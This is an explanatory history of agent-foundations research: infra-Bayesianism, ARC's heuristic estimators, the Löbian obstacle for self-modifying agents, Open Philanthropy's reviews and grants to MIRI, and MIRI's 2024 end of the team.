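Learning theory also had a gap, because most of its guarantees for agents assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. One of its hypotheses is correct about the even-numbered bits, but none fits the odd-numbered ones. An ordinary Bayesian agent may then fail to learn the pattern in the even-numbered bits.

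Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent can therefore have a definite theory of the even bits of a sequence and leave the odd ones completely open. It chooses the action whose expected utility is highest in the worst case within the set. Using a set also helps with Newcomb's problem, where the predictor simulates the agent, so the agent cannot simulate the predictor in turn and its hypotheses cannot include an exact model of the predictor.

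In March 2021, Kosoy told the podcast AXRP that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, including counterfactual mugging. A year later, she told Filan that she did not yet have a good solution for programs that read each other's code, a setting where FairBot had worked since 2012.

The old problem that an agent can do permanent harm by exploring, for example by pressing a button that destroys the world, also came back. Learning theorists usually try to prove regret bounds, which limit how much a learner loses compared with someone who knew the environment from the start. Suppose one of two doors leads permanently to a good place and the other permanently to a bad one. A learner that doesn't know which is which cannot guarantee low regret. Kosoy calls such irreversible steps traps, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists them among its unsolved problems. One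 of Kosoy's proposals is to give the agent a computer so that it can learn by running programs, most of which do no lasting harm.

### Estimates where proofs are out of reach

Paul Christiano had helped create modal agents, the 2013 logic and reflective oracles. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded, he and his colleagues turned to questions that are precise but too hard to settle by proof, such as how quickly a simulated room cools when someone opens the window. They expected questions about modern machine learning systems to be too hard to settle this way as well. Mark Xu, one of the researchers, told Filan (2023) that ARC hoped a theory of how to reason about such questions would give a mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly", meaning roughly a case where a neural network produces its output for an unusual reason.

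Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, started from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y].

Twin primes are pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. Treating x and x + 2 being prime as independent events gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² for the pair, and so about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Further arguments can improve this estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the corrections known in 2022 raised the original estimate by about 30 per cent.

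Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that such estimates, unlike proofs, can be wrong. The same rule predicts with probability 1 that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x. But one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection between the two numbers.

A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has moved further from it. Someone could usually mislead the estimator by choosing which valid arguments to present.

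ARC could not simply use logical induction. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on seeing the argument above, because it learns to trust such arguments only after many of them have made good predictions. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that recognises a good argument directly.

The researchers listed six properties that the estimator should have and knew of no method with all six. To study the problem in a simple setting, they tried to estimate how often a logical circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. One small circuit outputs 1 when two intermediate values differ. Treating every step as independent gives a probability of 47 per cent, but the true figure is 25 per cent because the two values depend on a shared input. The obvious fix is to track such correlations, but their best attempt to do this often produced "probabilities"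 below 0 or above 1.

ARC's later *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* discusses another principle that estimates should satisfy, but does not settle how to state it correctly. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former ARC intern, argues that the statistical and logical parts of the project do not combine into the single language ARC had hoped for. A working estimator would answer this objection, but ARC did not have one in 2022.

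### Which tests carried weight

In each of these cases, an impossibility theorem showed researchers which demand to weaken, but it didn't determine which formalism they chose. Löb's theorem led to more limited kinds of trust, the liar sentences led to a reflection principle that works in one direction, and traps led to learning theorems that exclude irreversible steps. MIRI kept working with proofs for years after it knew their limits because it had no probabilistic tool that could do the same job.

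Researchers faulted several formalisms for depending on irrelevant details. For example, whether programs cooperate through Löb's theorem can depend on which of two trusted theories they use. Kosoy similarly objects that reflective oracles require all agents to use the same oracle, which amounts to coordinating their designs in advance. Christiano and colleagues turned this kind of complaint into a formal requirement that repeating or reordering the arguments must not change the estimate.

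The best evidence for a new formalism was that many desired properties followed from a single definition. Logical induction did best by this standard. According to a passage quoted in *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, MIRI valued infra-Bayesianism for a similar reason, since it seemed to apply to problems as different as decision theory, reflection and combining probability with logic. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes Kosoy's method as "desiderata-first", meaning that she states exactly what an algorithm should achieve, then looks for algorithms that provably achieve it. In 2022 ARC, like MIRI in April 2016, had a list of desired properties but no method that had them all.

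A formalism can easily pass this test too early, because its designers choose which properties to list. "Logical Induction" presented a long list of theorems about beliefs. Researchers discovered the formalism's trouble with the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge when they tried to use it for decisions.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a scientific research programme as a hard core of assumptions that scientists protect by adjusting other hypotheses around it. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. The ladder of theories looks degenerating by this standard, and logical induction looks progressive, because it gave results beyond the two requirements it was meant to meet. But Lakatos was writing about theories that observations can contradict. No observation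 can refute a formalism, and its theorems remain true even if researchers abandon it. The researchers also kept their problems and changed what Lakatos would have called the hard core. Christiano, for example, worked in four of these formalisms. Lakatos's view that a degenerating programme can recover, and that staying with one therefore need not be irrational, fits this history better.

### Returning to the questions of 2013

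*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 paper that was mostly about proofs but left open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should make decisions. Demski and colleagues took up that question in *Understanding Trust*. In 2013, Armstrong pointed out a possible way around Löb's theorem, but designing an agent that could use it took much longer, and even the 2025 theorems rely on strong assumptions.

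With Payor's lemma, researchers who already wanted a probabilistic theory returned to provability logic for an argument that used fewer rules. *Comparing Payor & Löb* sketches a decision procedure from the lemma, but this procedure is close to the older, proof-based one only because of Löb's theorem, so the connection does not carry over to probabilities.

Other researchers still see possible uses for the formalisms they did not adopt. Kosoy thinks logical induction might still be useful in agents that learn by running programs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that theories of inductive reasoning could help set the standards for judging a heuristic estimator.

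### Choosing a formalism when proofs are cheap

Until recently, a formalism also had to be worth the labour of proving things in it. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski describes how this changed for him in 2026, after he spent two months working with Claude on trust between logical inductors. He felt the latest model had passed a tipping point because he could keep making progress. But he was not confident that this was faster than the old way of working, since it drew his attention to intuitions and away from the mathematics.

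He expects impressive mathematics to become weaker evidence of good ideas. When an economist published an elaborate model, the effort suggested that they had thought the matter through. AI can now produce such a model without that thought. Lean rejects invalid arguments, but it can't check whether a model describes the world well. Demski warns that one can easily get the theorem one wants by adding assumptions.

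Making proofs easier to produce affects some tests of a formalism more than others. It should help researchers find impossibility theorems and counterexamples sooner, so they may spend less time patching a system that cannot work. A long list of theorems from one definition will count for less than it did in 2016, unless someone checks what each theorem assumes. People also still have to judge whether a result depends on a detail that shouldn't matter, because that judgment concerns what the model is supposed to represent.

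Demski's own project shows that checked mathematics can still have an old defect. The agent in his setup takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as some earlier agents based on logical induction did, but this does not make any of the setup's theorems false. He calls the backlog of results that nobody has properly understood "intellectual debt".

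## Whether the line of work was worth continuing

Choosing between formalisms assumes that theories of ideal agents are worth building. Critics questioned that assumption while MIRI's proof-based work was still new, and MIRI stopped employing a team for it in 2024.

### An argument in 2013

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013) that people often discover theoretical ideas long after they could have. One of his examples was a probabilistic logic from that year, which built on ideas from the 1940s. He thought easy discoveries remained in neglected areas, and that MIRI had been making some of them.

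Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who worked on machine learning and program verification, thought results about modal agents came easily because MIRI had invented that kind of decision theory and nobody else used it. He compared the work to his high-school hobby of inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties. He also doubted that the Löbian obstacle would be a problem for a real AI. He reasoned that people predict their own behaviour well enough despite Löb's theorem, and that engineers regularly prove facts about particular programs even though no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do.

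Paul Christiano, who had proposed the probabilistic logic, agreed that Muehlhauser overstated its significance. But he pointed out that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people can reason this way, theorists have yet to fully explain how.

Benja Fallenstein replied that ordinary human reasoning is not reliable enough for the job. She imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. It would either go wrong somewhere or lack the confidence to make most of the changes. Keeping the total risk from a billion changes to 1 per cent requires the risk from each to be about one in a hundred billion. Formal proof was the only way she knew to reach such confidence.

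Steinhardt suggested that the AI could make only changes that are easy to check. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every possible move between groups, which would make checking a change a routine calculation. More generally, it could require a proof that each change is safe. Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from this requirement. The first AI in a long series cannot examine the design of the millionth, so it would have to trust its successors' proofs in general, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

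Steinhardt eventually agreed that the main disagreement with Fallenstein was over whether an AI that rewrites itself could be safe enough if it used some kind of reasoning closer to human judgement than to logic. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely. Later results partly support Steinhardt, since a logical inductor can trust its later beliefs without meeting the Löbian obstacle. But its guarantees hold only eventually, with no bound on when, and they allow small errors, so they fall short of the near-certainty over a billion steps that Fallenstein wanted. She also admitted that she could not describe a real AI that would run into the obstacle, because she could not write down any AI capable of general reasoning in the real world.

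Another participant thought MIRI had probably overrated the importance of its claims about the obstacle, since experts in AI and automated proof had mostly ignored those claims or denied that they mattered.

### Twelve reviewers

Three years later, a funder asked the specialists directly. Open Philanthropy, which was considering a large grant to MIRI, asked for its most noteworthy recent results. MIRI sent five:

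- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on proofs about proofs in the HOL proof assistant
- an early draft of Kosoy's work on optimal estimators
- the two April 2016 papers on logical uncertainty, one about respecting logical relationships and one about learning frequencies
- logical induction, which was still unpublished.

Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

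In 2016, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all rely on deep learning, so this last judgment matters more than it did then.

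Soares had written down his predictions before the reviews came in:

| Work | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | What Open Philanthropy reported |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting logical relationships | 20% | technically nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Learning frequencies | 8% | technically nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | very mixed reviews |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 10% | technically impressive |

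Soares was right to expect a cool reception overall, but wrong about the HOL paper, which its one outside reviewer admired. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found several problems in the main proof of the frequency paper but thought the proof could be repaired, and MIRI published clarifications. The review did not cover the grain of truth result, which Soares had expected to do best.

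MIRI had told the funder that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, their reaction is weak evidence of how much progress MIRI made. But the claim also left the funder with no outside check on MIRI's opinion of its own work.

Soares accepted many of the criticisms and defended logic only as the best tool available at the time. He answered the objection that real agents will rely on heuristics by saying that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. One reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, not what happens in the limit. The reviewer's example of good research was a recent fix for a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate the value of its options. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do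 it without MIRI's help.

He traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. MIRI was more pessimistic about aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI comes first. None of the five results tested either belief.

In an email written before the reviews, Yudkowsky said that most of the work's benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved, and then from solutions with simple cores. He did not expect the complicated parts of the mathematics to carry over to real AI, which implies that the work should not be judged by how difficult or impressive its theorems are.

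Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. Its staff were unsure of their judgment, since few people were qualified to assess the work and MIRI had studied the risks for years when hardly anyone else did. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem.

### Dewey's 10 per cent

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He reconstructed MIRI's case as an argument from ignorance: designers who do not know how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even small mistakes may be catastrophic, so designers need a satisfying theory first. He agreed that AIXI and other existing theories were inadequate and that some design mistakes could be disastrous.

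But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. AIXI had been around for years without doing so, although two accomplished researchers told him that it inspired them. He also thought it might be impossible to approximate such a theory in practice without losing the properties that made it attractive.

Dewey put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 per cent, if researchers did little other alignment work. Taking other work into account, he lowered this to about 10 per cent. He instead favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which fitted existing machine learning. If theory turned out to be necessary, he expected failures in earlier systems to reveal some of the gaps.

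Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This minor decision was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares wanted theory to help designers avoid early choices of this kind. He also argued that probability theory had been useful to machine learning without being a blueprint for any particular system, and hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

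Few AI researchers supported the agenda, and Dewey counted this against it. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put them off. He believed this had happened in philosophy, because a few philosophers who had seriously studied MIRI's decision theory thought well of it, while the profession mostly ignored it. He knew of no comparable group of outside experts for agent foundations.

Even so, 10 per cent was enough for Dewey to support some of the research, since few others would do or fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the theory mattered more than it seemed to. A reader of *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a post that shared the assessment, quoted a similar argument that MIRI's work was useful as part of a varied portfolio because it relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring. This argument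 justifies funding a small team, but not making the theory a main priority of the whole field.

### One enthusiastic reader

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Dewey had found this kind of supporter missing.

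Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left the funder sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" was much more robust. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had since funded other groups. The grant page does not name the reviewer or give the reasons for the praise, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewer was praising the mathematics or its relevance to safety.

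Two more large grants followed:

| Year | Amount | Open Philanthropy's stated view |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | still sceptical, but impressed by one review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | pros and cons much as before |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | pros and cons much as before |

The four grants add up to about $14.6 million. The rising amounts don't show that Open Philanthropy grew more confident in agent foundations, since its stated view hardly changed after 2017. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee set the size of the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgements. The money was also for MIRI as a whole, and MIRI had by then moved most of its effort to other work.

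### MIRI changes direction

MIRI's *2018 Update* described a research programme begun in 2017. Its staff were writing software to test their intuitions about alignment and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections. MIRI said it started the programme mainly because good engineers could work on these projects, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician, and because it was alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. Work on agent foundations continued alongside the new programme.

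In the update, MIRI also gave its fullest account of what both programmes were for. It called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he no longer was, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. MIRI said that work on problems like those in agent foundations was meant to give later developers a clear view of the task, and that the solutions were not meant to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned AI.

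MIRI kept most of the new research private. Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem, and wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually". Without the paper, outsiders could not judge his claim.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Work had also gone too slowly for the time he thought was left. MIRI was cutting back this newer, software-based programme, though some readers took the news as the end of agent foundations. The update also named two pieces of theory as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year: infra-Bayesianism, and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary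 between agent and world.

A change in MIRI's priorities ended the Agent Foundations team in 2024. MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and communications were now its top focus. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. The team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June. A member of MIRI's communications staff wrote, in reply to a post by the forum user Roko, that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

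MIRI concluded that research on the theory of agents would produce answers too late, a judgement as much about how quickly AI is advancing as about the research. Neither the failure in 2020 nor the decision in 2024 depended on a flaw in the theory, and MIRI did not retract a theorem or say that the questions were misguided.

### After the team left

Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding yet. Later that year, in *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He was preparing to mentor newcomers without pay through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme that asked participants for ten hours a week.

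Demski's position had improved by January 2026. Grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and would cover 2026, and he was raising money for 2027 on Manifund, a site where donors can support individual projects. Four people had joined his camp project, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*. That paper and its sequel came out through the 2024 and 2025 editions of ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment. He was also due to mentor researchers at MATS in summer 2026.

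ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that it and MATS scholars were continuing work on infra-Bayesianism, and that it was splitting the project off. It also had high hopes for a new funding stream from ARIA, a British government research agency. Researchers at Google and in universities have published on reflective oracles and on programs that read each other's code. Research on the subject has therefore continued beyond the institution where it began, but the work on trusting a successor, MIRI's original problem, depends on a few people with short-term funding.

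### Designs or clearer questions

The strongest case against the theory is that developers built powerful AI without using its theorems, even if those theorems are correct and interesting. The theorems describe agents with explicit utilities, beliefs about every sentence or unlimited computing time, and nobody has shown how to find such agents in a trained neural network. Demski, who still believes in the work, wrote in 2024 that tiling results had a long way to go before they could yield concrete, non-obvious advice about real problems. The theory might have been useful in 50 years, but that does not help people who have to make decisions now. MIRI had hoped that basic research might change which kind of AI came first, but gradient descent remained the standard method, and MIRI's own search for an alternative failed.

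Defenders can answer that this judges the work by a goal it did not have. Yudkowsky emphasized clear questions before he knew the 2016 reviewers' verdict, so the defence is not just an excuse for it. Basic concepts can also take a long time to become useful, and may do so in ways nobody planned. Before this research, there was no precise account of why an agent might fail to trust its own successor, or of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Anyone who proposes a self-improving AI can now check the proposal against known failures such as the procrastination paradox.

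*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety. Part of the controversy comes from two different hopes for it. One is that clearer concepts will help developers foresee and fix safety problems, even without a complete mathematical theory. The other is that a precise theory will let someone build an agent they fully understand. Nobody has built such an agent, which counts heavily against the second hope but much less against the first.

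Deconfusion can, however, be judged by whether AI developers use it. In 2018 MIRI wanted to pass its understanding on to the people who would need it before they built advanced AI. If developers never use the concepts, the work has also failed by that standard, even if the researchers now think more clearly. MIRI conceded that the evidence for deconfusion was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. In a comment on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and its ideas foundational to wider discussions of agency. This was a personal opinion about the team's influence on discussion, not on how anyone builds AI.

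Almost everyone who has judged the work had some stake in it. MIRI was raising money and Open Philanthropy was explaining its grants. Steinhardt had argued against the research in 2013, before he helped review it, and Christiano had helped create some of it. Demski needed funding. Their testimony is most convincing where it goes against their interests, as when MIRI reported a failure or Demski admitted how far his results were from practice. It is also a good record of why people started, funded and stopped the research. It cannot show what the same researchers would have found with another ten years, or what they would have achieved by working on neural networks instead.
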